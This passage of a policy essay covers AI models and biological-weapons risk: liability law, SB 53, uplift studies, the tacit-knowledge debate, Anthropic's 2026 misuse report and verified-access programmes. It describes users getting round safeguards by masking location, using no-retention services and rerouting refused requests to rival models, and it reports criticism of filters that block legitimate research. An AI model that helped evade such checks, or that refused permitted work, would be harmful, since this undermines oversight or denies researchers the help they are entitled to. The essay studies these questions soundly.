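Garcia could point to the missing age check without asking the court to assess anything the characters wrote. A biology filter is different because it is meant to block answers on a particular subject. To find that a provider should have blocked the answer to question (c), a jury would have to decide that the answer was too dangerous to give. The provider would then have a strong argument that the claim was really about information, and that product law does not cover information, as the Ninth Circuit held in the mushroom case.

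Conway's reasoning offers no clear way to separate the two. She treated harmful conversations as a result of design, but training shapes everything a model writes, so a plaintiff could describe almost any objection to an answer as an objection to the design. The essay *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, which Libertarian Guide reposted, argues that she sidestepped the First Amendment by limiting the product claim to features such as age checks and controls on indecent content. But a control on indecent content still requires someone to decide what is indecent.

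If a court did treat the claim as one about content, the victims might have little else to rely on. People can sue for defamation over a chatbot's false statements about them. In July 2026 a judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with such a suit against Google, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). But defamation requires a false statement, so it would not cover the answer to question (c), which is dangerous because it is accurate.

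Plaintiffs would have a stronger case if a provider's own safeguards had failed. Besides design defects, product law covers manufacturing defects, in which a product departs from its maker's intended design, such as a car that leaves the factory missing a bolt. The maker is liable for these no matter how careful it was. The lapse that gave Anthropic's contractors unfiltered answers might count as a manufacturing defect, because the company had meant the filters to run. If someone had used an unfiltered answer to hurt people, a court could have compared the system with Anthropic's own plans instead of deciding which answers were too dangerous. A provider that had never planned a filter would not face this kind of claim.

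## Whether an answer adds to what is already published

If victims sued a provider for leaving out a biology filter, the provider would probably argue that the attacker could have learned the same things from a textbook. The publication view depends on a similar claim. A library holds only published texts, and a model that repeats them adds little to what an attacker can find out. But a model that can work out why an experiment failed is doing an expert's job, and its provider is more like a consultant. If that help is what a would-be attacker lacks, the model may also be worth guarding like a dangerous material.

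### California's two ideas

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, includes both ideas. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing "catastrophic risk", summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state. The law does not ban dangerous answers. Much of what it requires depends on what counts as a catastrophic risk.

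AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the law's definition of catastrophic risk. A model poses such a risk if it could foreseeably and materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. One way is by "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This criterion concerns the quality of the help, as the consultant view does.

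The law then makes an exception consistent with the publication view, excluding risks from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". The public source can't be a foundation model, the law's term for a large general-purpose model. A developer therefore can't excuse an answer by showing that a rival's chatbot or a free open-weight model would have given it too. Anthropic chose the same baseline in 2023. The law doesn't specify whether the exception applies if a model writes a guide and someone posts it on a website.

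The exception works well for question (a), because any good encyclopedia explains how a disease spreads. Question (b), which asks for a summary of published laboratory methods, is harder. Suppose the methods are scattered over forty papers that conflict on some points. Every fact in the summary is public, but no published source combines the facts or resolves the conflicts. The exception covers almost any summary a model could write from public papers if "form" refers only to the facts, but very few if it also refers to their selection and arrangement. The judge who blocked the hydrogen bomb article thought that selecting and connecting public facts could itself be dangerous, but nothing in SB 53 indicates whether the legislators agreed.

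With troubleshooting, it is harder still to say whether an answer adds to what is published. A manual might list twenty reasons why a virus fails to grow, including the one that explains the failure in question (c). The model picks out that reason from the user's description. The reason was already public, but nobody had published the diagnosis. The wording of the law adds to the difficulty, because the definition refers to "assistance" and the exception to "information". A prosecutor could argue that a diagnosis is assistance and that the exception does not cover it. A developer could reply that a chatbot's assistance consists entirely of information. The developer could also find a public source for every reply in a long conversation, even if the conversation as a whole gave the user the help an expert would have given.

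The exception clearly does not cover knowledge that a model is the first to produce, such as the cryptographic findings that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld.

Developers will be the first to apply the exception, when they decide which risks to assess. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and a phrase like "substantially similar" is vague enough to be read in many ways in good faith. Each year from January 2027, a state department must suggest updates to several of the law's definitions, but "catastrophic risk" is not among them.

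### Test questions

Early trials of how much a model adds to what is available on the internet supported the publication view. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a 2024 OpenAI trial with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 improved the planning of a biological threat at most mildly, and the improvement could have been due to chance. RAND found no significant difference between the attack plans of teams with and without a model. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) cited the same lack of evidence and quoted a US government commission's conclusion that language models "do not provide new information" beyond the internet. RAND tested models from the summer of 2023, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

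By 2025, models were doing better than specialists on written tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems in virology. Each question has a list of statements, and the candidate must select all the true ones and no others. Random guessing on a question with five statements would succeed about once in 32 tries, so even good scores look low. o3 beat 94% of the experts on this test, and METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that the experts were answering questions in their own specialties. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has since reported that an unreleased model outperformed all of them.

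A test like this measures a model's knowledge, but not whether a novice can extract it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no biology experience difficult problems to solve on a computer. The problems came from eight tests, and the longest took up to 13 hours. Some participants had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models from mid-2025.

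Novices with models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 5% for novices with the internet alone and 22% for experts. Overall, the novices with models beat the internet group on seven of the eight tests and the experts on three of the four with expert scores. About 90% of the novices with models gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards.

These results have some weaknesses. Only ten people, all from non-scientific backgrounds, took the written and multiple-choice tests. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not ask colleagues. The models alone often outscored the novices using them. This suggests that the novices sometimes rejected good advice or asked for it badly, so a more skilful user might have gained more.

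The only test on which models did not help is the most relevant to the publication view. It was a long virology problem, and the researchers gave every participant the published paper that described the key method. The internet group scored 58% and the group with models 53%, which is not a meaningful difference. One explanation is that on the other tests the models mostly helped people find the right publication, much as a good librarian could, and so had little to add once everyone had it.

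But other evidence from the same study points towards the consultant view. In the participants' written answers, access to a model was associated with many more corrections of major errors, and with no clear change in how much independent research people did. Correcting a client's mistakes is part of a consultant's job. The estimate is very imprecise, though, and the result on the virology problem is also uncertain, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer. The study does not settle whether the models acted more like librarians or consultants.

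### Plans on paper

Other trials ask people to plan an attack, which is closer to the danger that lawmakers have in mind. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's trial of plans for acquiring a biological weapon, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet. A ratio of about 2.5 could mean a rise from 10 marks out of 100 to 25, or from 35 to 88, and a plan that scored 88 would be far more worrying than one that scored 25.

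Gupta and several co-authors work for Amazon. Their own study separated a model's help in planning an attack from the start from its help in improving an existing plan. One group of novices used a model throughout, a second used only a search engine, and a third used a search engine on the first day and a model on the second. The novices had very little relevant training, such as a single college microbiology course for the biological scenarios. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used a model.

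In several of the four weapon categories, the specialists sometimes rated the model's instructions as good as an expert teacher's. But Gupta and colleagues could confirm a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. A model can apparently give "expert-level assistance" without leaving novices measurably better off than they would be with a search engine, so the two parts of the definition in California's SB 53 can conflict when applied to the same answers.

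In the study's test of revised plans, no group spent a second day improving its plans without a model, so any improvement could partly reflect the extra day's work.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer, small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial compared Reflection's Beam model with an existing model, Kimi K3, because the company wanted to know what releasing Beam would add to the risk from models that people could already use. That may be a sensible question for a developer, but the comparison can't show whether Beam's answers go beyond public sources in SB 53's sense, because the law does not accept another model as a public source.

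Reflection acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant, and that nobody tested in a laboratory whether the plans would work.

### From a score to a finished project

Zhang and colleagues' result shows why a ratio such as Anthropic's 2.53 does not measure how much more likely an attack has become.

The headline figure, that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy. The internet group answered about 5% of questions correctly, so its odds of a correct answer were 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is a probability of 18% (0.219 / 1.219). The reported adjusted figure is just over 17%, so the chance of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 3.4, or 12 percentage points.

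The effect on a whole project depends on how the project works. The table uses 5% and 17% and assumes that each attempt is independent.

| What the project needs | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer at the first try | 5% | 17% | 3.4 |
| Three correct answers in a row, each at the first try | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 200 | 39 |
| One correct answer in up to 20 tries | 64% | 98% | 1.5 |

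A long chain of steps can turn a modest advantage into a very large ratio, although the project will still usually fail. If people can see that they have failed and try again, the internet group largely catches up. Real laboratory work has many steps, and people can repeat most of them. But no written answer can complete the steps that must be done by hand, and a novice who can't do one essential step will fail with or without the model, whatever the ratio of the scores.

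Even if models improved people's laboratory work, attacks would not increase in proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future laboratory trial found that models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Most people who could cause an outbreak presumably don't want to, and anyone who wants to needs more than laboratory skill.

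### Novices in a real laboratory

In the largest trial of hands-on work, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 people eight weeks to complete five tasks. The participants, most of them undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. Three core tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a kind of virus that doctors use in gene therapy.

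Participants were randomly assigned to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off, or to use only the internet. Without a protocol, they had to work out the methods themselves and choose their materials from a list that included useless ones, but they could try each task as often as they liked. Staff judged the results without knowing which group a sample came from.

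*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). On this measure, models that could outscore virologists on written tests did not help.

The detailed results are more mixed. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who had attended nearly every session. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a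 plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that models make success less likely, to 2.62.

The trial was too small to support a firmer conclusion about the core tasks. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group to finish them, and a separate panel of experts and forecasters had expected 12%. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The work was also easier than a real project, because the laboratory was already equipped and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous process.

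Earlier hands-on trials had ten participants or fewer. Reflection says it has begun its own laboratory trials, but for now Active Site's trial is the only large one, and all the models in it are more than a year old.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't pass on in text. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how a movement should look. Participants with models lost confidence in them over the weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped.

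In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer another explanation. They and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND read the participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA task. Before any lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right way to join them, a step that requires only a computer. The original analysis recorded that 56 participants with access to models had requested the correct pieces. Only 12 finished the task, so most of them seemed to have failed at the lab work.

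Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the correct ones, but then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues count only 29 people whose final attempt could have worked. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the manual part was 41%, not the 21% that the original count implied. The models had often given wrong advice about which pieces to use, but the researchers found that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes.

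The higher figure may be an overestimate, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and the others might not have done as well even with better advice. Even so, the reanalysis makes it hard to treat the trial as proof that the need for tacit knowledge will stop novices. Wrong advice was part of the barrier in 2025, and that part has been shrinking.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

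In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) think that safety assessments have relied far too much on tacit knowledge. In a June 2025 draft, they went further and called it a mistake to assume that developing a biological weapon requires such knowledge. They point to a Norwegian extremist who made explosives for a 2011 attack without formal training. They also examine how scientists have documented the construction of viruses, and conclude that a model can put the necessary steps into words. They questioned three models from 2024 about reconstructing a known virus and judged the guidance accurate.

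This argument weakens the case for restricting models. The Norwegian succeeded years before a chatbot could have advised him. If written instructions were enough for him, then public sources were enough, and his case shows the danger of published information at least as much as the danger of AI. To show that a model adds something, Brent and McKelvey need their further claim that it can guide a user through the work. Their evidence is that experts approved of the model's side of a conversation, which doesn't show that a novice could follow the advice successfully. Explosives are also a doubtful guide to viruses, which are sensitive to contamination and small changes in handling in a way that most chemicals are not.

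Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies the history of weapons programmes, makes the opposing case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. When the Soviet Union moved production of its anthrax weapon to a plant in Kazakhstan, the staff there received samples and extensive instructions, but they still needed five years and scientists from the institute that had designed the weapon working beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three of those years.

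On this account, tacit knowledge includes more than tips that nobody has written down. Experts do some important things without knowing that they do them, and some knowledge belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. A model can't learn either kind from published text, and experts can't explain to a chatbot what they don't know they are doing.

Ouagrham-Gormley adds that novices cannot judge the advice they get, whereas a trained biologist may notice when a model makes a serious error. The reanalysis of Active Site's trial supports both this point and Brent and McKelvey's. The models were wrong about the DNA, and many participants used the wrong pieces. As models make fewer errors, however, it matters less whether the user can catch them.

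Olvera makes the same argument in *Tacit Knowledge*, starting with the most ordinary laboratory skill, moving small amounts of liquid. Students may need more than 50 attempts to get it right, and an instruction such as "gently" means something different for each material. Olvera's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with about $1 billion and its own scientists, which sprayed what it thought was anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood and hurt nobody. But one of the cult's mistakes was to use a harmless strain, which looks more like a gap in ordinary knowledge than a lack of practical skill. A reader with laboratory experience replied to Olvera that basic coordination and first-year chemistry are enough for most of this work.

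Some of the disagreement comes from using "tacit knowledge" for very different abilities. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio rank these abilities by how long they take to learn. Simple manual techniques take days with a teacher and weeks without one, recognising common failures takes weeks or months, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills, which thousands of students acquire every year.

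Active Site's results give them some support. More than half of the people who had only the internet learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. The Soviet example also may not carry over, because the plant in Kazakhstan was trying to produce a weapon in quantity, whereas someone who wanted to start an outbreak with a contagious virus might need much less. Ouagrham-Gormley could answer that even a small amount has to survive several stages of processing, each requiring its own skills, and that SecureBio's scale covers only laboratory work.

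The scale also helps with question (c). If the user's virus failed to grow for a common reason, the explanation is probably in a manual, and SB 53's exception arguably applies. But if the failure is new, no public source contains the answer, and working it out would take years of experience. The user can't tell which kind of failure it is, and the provider may not be able to either.

Automation could eventually make part of the dispute irrelevant, because it could supply the skill that a user lacks. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run the equipment. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare its materials and deal with some breakdowns, and the experiments involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. Turner points out that nobody has shown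 that the laboratory lets novices do dangerous work.

### The experiment that would decide

Another trial comparing a newer model with the internet would be valuable, but it would not settle the main disagreement. If the novices failed again, Brent and McKelvey could blame the model's advice, while Ouagrham-Gormley could blame the novices' lack of hands-on skill. If they succeeded, a supporter of the publication view could say that the model had only saved them time searching for published information.

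A better trial would use a harmless virus, require participants to complete the whole process from beginning to end, and divide novices at random into four groups:

- people with only the internet
- people with the internet and a set of the best published manuals, which experts had chosen for the task
- people with the internet and a leading model without its filters
- people with the internet and a human expert, who could answer questions only in writing

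The fourth group matters most for the dispute over tacit knowledge because its members would have excellent written advice but no hands-on help. If most of them failed, the critics would be right that such advice is not enough. If most succeeded, Brent and McKelvey would be right, and any gap between this group and the group with a model would show how far the model fell short of an expert.

Comparing people who use the model with people who use the manuals would test the publication view. If both groups did equally well, the model's contribution would be to find and organise public text, and tighter rules for the model than for the manuals would be hard to justify. If people with the model did clearly better, that would show the model was adding something like a consultant's judgment. SB 53's exception also seems to call for this comparison, since the comparison measures the model against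 the best public source rather than whatever a beginner happens to find.

Such a trial would be expensive. If about 6.6% of the internet group finished, as in Active Site's trial, detecting a doubling of that rate would take roughly 300 people in each group, or 1,200 in total. Researchers could use fewer people if they counted how many steps each person completed, or allowed more time so that more people finished. They could also recruit biology graduates, who have the basic manual skills and could catch some of a model's errors. Graduates may gain more from a model than novices do, and Active Site's trial provides very little evidence about them.

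Even the larger trial would not fully answer Ouagrham-Gormley, because no ethical experiment could cover the later stages of making a weapon. Active Site published its results six months after its own trial ended, and developers had already released newer models by then. The result from the group with a human expert would stay relevant for longer, because if novices can't succeed with the best written advice a person can give, a better chatbot is unlikely to change that unless it can also watch them work.

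## Whether the provider can know who is asking and why

People can send question (c) in the same words whether they are asking because a vaccine project has stalled or because a planned attack has stalled. The danger depends on who receives the model's answer, however much that answer adds to what is published.

The older precedents differ on whether the supplier has to know who is asking and why. A bookseller need not know anything about a customer, a laboratory may ship a dangerous agent only to an approved recipient, and a consultant has to understand the client's aim to give good advice. A provider that cannot learn who its users are or what they want cannot do a consultant's job and has to treat everyone alike, as a publisher does.

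A provider usually starts with an email address, a payment method, an IP address and whatever the user writes. The first three are easy to fake or borrow. The conversation often reveals more, because people with a real problem tend to paste in real documents.

### Five cases from 2026

The best public evidence of what a provider can learn is in the biology section of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat intelligence report published on 10 September. It covers activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic knew of no other company that had published evidence of possible biological weapons work on its own platform. It withheld the names of countries and institutions, described the people involved as working scientists, and did not accuse them of intending harm.

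In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of severe pain, in ways that might help it spread and evade immunity. Anthropic's staff looked into the request because the application seemed to come from civilian researchers but listed a military research institute as the site of the work.

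Investigators traced one request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform routed its traffic through the United States to hide its origin, and used a service that did not retain conversations. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform could send it to a competitor's model.

Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the relay networks and told the authorities and the affected AI companies. The operator was back within days, and the research also continued. Claude helped edit papers that now described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function.

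The same month, Anthropic found a researcher outside the US who was using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher had hidden their location, but worked at what looked like a credible institution and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on the stronger models block this kind of work, so all of it took place on two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic judged that the models' help was mostly clerical.

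Another account had a randomly generated email address and shared network connections with accounts that Anthropic had already banned. It belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox. The filters let it through, partly because it focused on weakening a virus.

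The last two cases concerned toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. One researcher compiled an atlas of venom components and built a system for designing variants, with the stated goal of finding painkillers and other medicines. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic had built its filters to keep novices from making known weapons, so they mostly left both researchers alone, as intended.

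### What the company could establish

Anthropic could tell that these users were evading its location rules, and their documents revealed research plans and links to state institutions, but it could not tell what the research was ultimately for. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, conceded this about the chikungunya work in an interview with the New York Times. Volz writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company erred on the side of caution because missing a malicious user could have severe consequences.

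In the toxin cases, Anthropic closed both researchers' accounts because they had used Claude from places where the company does not allow it, so the bans did not depend on knowing the purpose of the work. If the researchers had worked in a permitted country, Anthropic would have had to decide whether the research itself was unacceptable. Its filters had already let most of that research through.

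Asking users about their purpose would be of limited help because they can lie. In a weapons case from the same report, someone designing a system to intercept torpedoes claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector. Anthropic concluded that the person was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer.

A user can also be honest but mistaken about the purpose of their work. Most of the thousands of researchers employed by Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Such a researcher would pass an identity check and sincerely describe a peaceful purpose.

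The reseller's account shows a more basic problem, which is that requests from one account do not necessarily come from one person. A provider looking for a suspicious series of requests may mistake a dozen strangers' requests for one person's.

### Koblentz's objection

Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who reviewed the report before its release, told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced models, a stronger claim than Anthropic itself had made.

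Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes a more sceptical reader, Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University. Koblentz points out that the pathogens in the report are endemic in parts of the world and threaten public health now, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military institute does not prove there is a weapons programme either. The US military also pays for research on infectious diseases because they endanger its troops.

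To judge whether research belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to know what the scientist had published before, who funded the work, what else the institution did, and whether there was other evidence that the country had an active programme. A provider could look up some of this once it had a name, but little of it appears in a chat log.

Koblentz accepts that hiding from Anthropic could be a sign of secret weapons work, but it could also mean that scientists wanted the best tools for their research and careers. An anonymous expert similarly told Gounder that the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers trying to get the help their American and European counterparts already had.

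*Disincentivizing Bioweapons* cites a study of the 44 countries suspected of seeking biological weapons since 1915. Eighteen probably never had a programme, and three more only considered one. If suspicions about whole countries have been wrong nearly half the time, a company should not expect to judge its users much more accurately from a few weeks of messages.

The objection explains less fully why Anthropic was worried. In the chikungunya and bird flu cases, the company was concerned about what the researchers planned to do to the viruses as well as which viruses they had chosen. But the planned work doesn't settle their purpose either, since *Nature* and *Science* published similar bird flu research in 2012. Koblentz's point about endemic disease also doesn't apply to the toxins.

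Koblentz makes the stronger argument about what the cases prove, and Anthropic mostly agrees with him. The company presented them as evidence that state-linked scientists doing significant dual-use research routinely evade its controls, and denied that they showed an imminent threat. That does not mean Anthropic should have answered, because a provider, like a consultant, can decline to help with a dangerous experiment without proving that the person asking is a criminal.

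### Why most alarms are false

Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say how many had that potential. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, overstates the company's findings by describing all 35 as potentially concerning.

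That review started with institutions the company already distrusted. The proportion of innocent people must be far higher among ordinary users, which limits what even an excellent detector can do.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100,000 people ask a provider advanced biology questions in a year and 10 of them are planning an attack. The provider's detector catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 9 attackers. But 1% of 99,990 innocent people is about 1,000, so fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged users is an attacker:

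9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

Now suppose that human reviewers read every flagged conversation. They recognise 90% of the remaining attackers and clear 95% of the innocent users.

| Stage | Attackers | Innocent users | Attackers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Still suspected after review | 8 | 50 | 14% |

Review helps a great deal, but about six out of seven people still under suspicion have done nothing wrong. The real share of innocent people might be higher, because the unusual subject that set off the detector could also alarm the reviewer. It would certainly be higher if attackers were rarer. With one attacker among the 100,000, fewer than one in a thousand of the detector's flags would be correct.

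A more sensitive detector that caught all 10 attackers would raise their share of the flagged users only from 0.9% to 1%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise it to about 8%.

Whether flagging people is justified depends on what the provider then does to them. Refusing to answer 1,000 honest researchers may be reasonable if it hinders nine attackers and any one of them could cause thousands of deaths. Closing 1,000 accounts is harder to defend, and reporting that many people to the police would be harder still.

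### How verified access works

Verified access programmes invite legitimate users to prove who they are. OpenAI and Anthropic both run them for biology and cybersecurity.

A researcher or organisation first applies and explains the work. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply for the organisation. The research must also fit the institution's mission, so a vaccine institute should find it easier to justify work on a virus than a software company would.

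The provider then checks these claims. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Security firms that want to test systems by attacking them need further evidence, such as a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without one can show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs at least two certified testers and has recently done such work.

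The institution also has to vouch for its own people. OpenAI asks biology customers to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders and a named person who oversees access. They must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. Most must also agree to pay what OpenAI owes third parties if someone uses the access in breach of the terms. This gives the institution a financial reason to supervise its staff, though the money would cover only a small part of the damage from a major outbreak.

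Approved users then get fuller answers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as the same underlying system as Claude Fable 5.2, which the public can use, with only the safeguards changed. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* lists "wet-lab troubleshooting", which is what question (c) asks for, among the uses of the company's specialised biology models.

The main conditions in late 2026 vary considerably:

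| Programme | Who can apply | Selected conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Only the research described in the application |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with a business agreement, and labs at US universities | Internal research only; separate approval for the higher of two tiers |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life scientists, with Mythos open only to vetted organisations | 30-day storage of conversations by default |
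| Anthropic, cyber: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Decision usually due in two days |
| Anthropic, cyber: Red Team Access | Organisations | Up to 75 users; background checks; decision due in two weeks |
| Anthropic, cyber: Specialized Access | Organisations testing critical systems | Up to 25 users; review with the US government |

OpenAI runs a similar cybersecurity programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which George Liu mentions joining in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to a note on its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), but the academic plan is still only for US universities.

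Checks continue after approval. OpenAI requires an additional review for Research, the higher tier of GPT-Rosalind, but monitors it less strictly than the lower tier, Discovery, so institutions that accept more vetting at the start get less monitoring afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic can both withdraw access at their own discretion. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its user limit in either of the two higher cybersecurity tiers, all its users lose access until it is back within the limit, which should discourage it from sharing access widely.

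### What verification can prove

Verified access reduces the number of innocent users the detector flags. If 80,000 of the innocent users in the earlier example got verified and moved to a separate service, while all 10 attackers stayed behind, the same detector would flag 9 attackers and about 200 innocent people. Attackers would then make up just over 4% of the flagged users, compared with 0.9% before, and the reviewers would have far fewer conversations to read.

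Vetting users works only if attackers fail the checks, and an attacker who passed would get better answers than before. The Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would probably have passed.

Several of the scientists in Anthropic's report were evidently backed by real institutions, and could have described their work in terms that fit those institutions' missions. The obvious reason to reject them would have been their country or a military connection. In such cases, a provider that verifies users is judging which states and institutions to trust instead of one person's purpose.

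That may still be the best judgement available. Anthropic concluded from the toxin cases that no filter could separate helpful from harmful uses of such research, and that trusted-user programmes were the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. Weber also wants to limit them to trusted researchers. A provider can investigate an institution's record, and the institution can see what happens in its laboratories, but neither check is possible with an anonymous account.

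### Privacy

A provider that monitors scientific work sees research before it is published. Anthropic's staff examined grant applications and progress reports, which can contain a scientist's best ideas or a company's trade secrets. Anthropic wrote that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets useful for defence, and that early knowledge of their work could help with policy or, in extreme cases, law enforcement. A foreign scientist could reasonably avoid the provider for that reason.

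A provider without records has almost no way to investigate. The operators of the chikungunya platform used a service that kept no conversations because they wanted to hide what their users were asking. Records also affect what a company can be said to know, which matters for the knowledge offence in section 842(p).

Anthropic is working on a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which the customer stores the conversations on its own systems and Anthropic's automated monitoring checks them there. This would reduce the number of copies of sensitive research, but the research would not be private, because the monitoring would still check it for things to flag. Until the system is available, some cybersecurity customers can use Mythos 5.2 with no retention, but this exception does not cover biology.

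### Researchers who are shut out

Vetting people by their institution disadvantages those who don't have one. OpenAI's biology programmes admit only organisations and university laboratories. Sørensen, in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, writes that Anthropic's limits have frustrated many people doing legitimate research, including hobbyists in synthetic biology. The essay *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* accuses the company of "fear-mongering" and of making strong claims about risk without showing much competence in biology.

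The companies accept part of this criticism. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. When Anthropic expanded its support for scientists in August, it said biologists and chemists would still have to use its Opus models because Fable would continue to block their professional questions.

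Outsiders have some routes to access. Anthropic told applicants for its rare disease grants that projects likely to run into the biology filters might be eligible for exemptions. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, reported that OpenAI sponsors access for vetted outside developers who build tools for pandemic preparedness. People without access to any programme can still ask questions such as (a) and many versions of (b).

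A company can vet individuals, as Anthropic does in its cybersecurity programme, where an independent researcher can apply for Defense Access with a photo ID. Biology is harder because an ID doesn't show whether the applicant has a safe laboratory or anyone to supervise the work. A recognised laboratory could vouch for newcomers, which would help students more than hobbyists. Anthropic's plan for scientists already allows a verified lab leader to add other members of the lab.

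Scientists in blocked countries have no such route. Gounder lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among the places where Anthropic blocks Claude. Weber argues that it is imperative to deny these models to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea because those countries are still developing biological weapons. But the policy also excludes scientists there who track outbreaks or develop vaccines, and diseases spread across borders. Weber's argument seems strong enough to justify withholding the most capable answers, but it is a much weaker reason to block help with routine work such as reviewing literature.

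### Users who go elsewhere

People refused by one model can try another. The chikungunya platform did this automatically, and Gounder points out that Anthropic did not name the other model or say whether it answered. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching the attempts but stressed that its efforts were voluntary. No US policy requires developers to assess their models for serious biological risks, so a company with weaker safeguards can serve users its rivals refuse.

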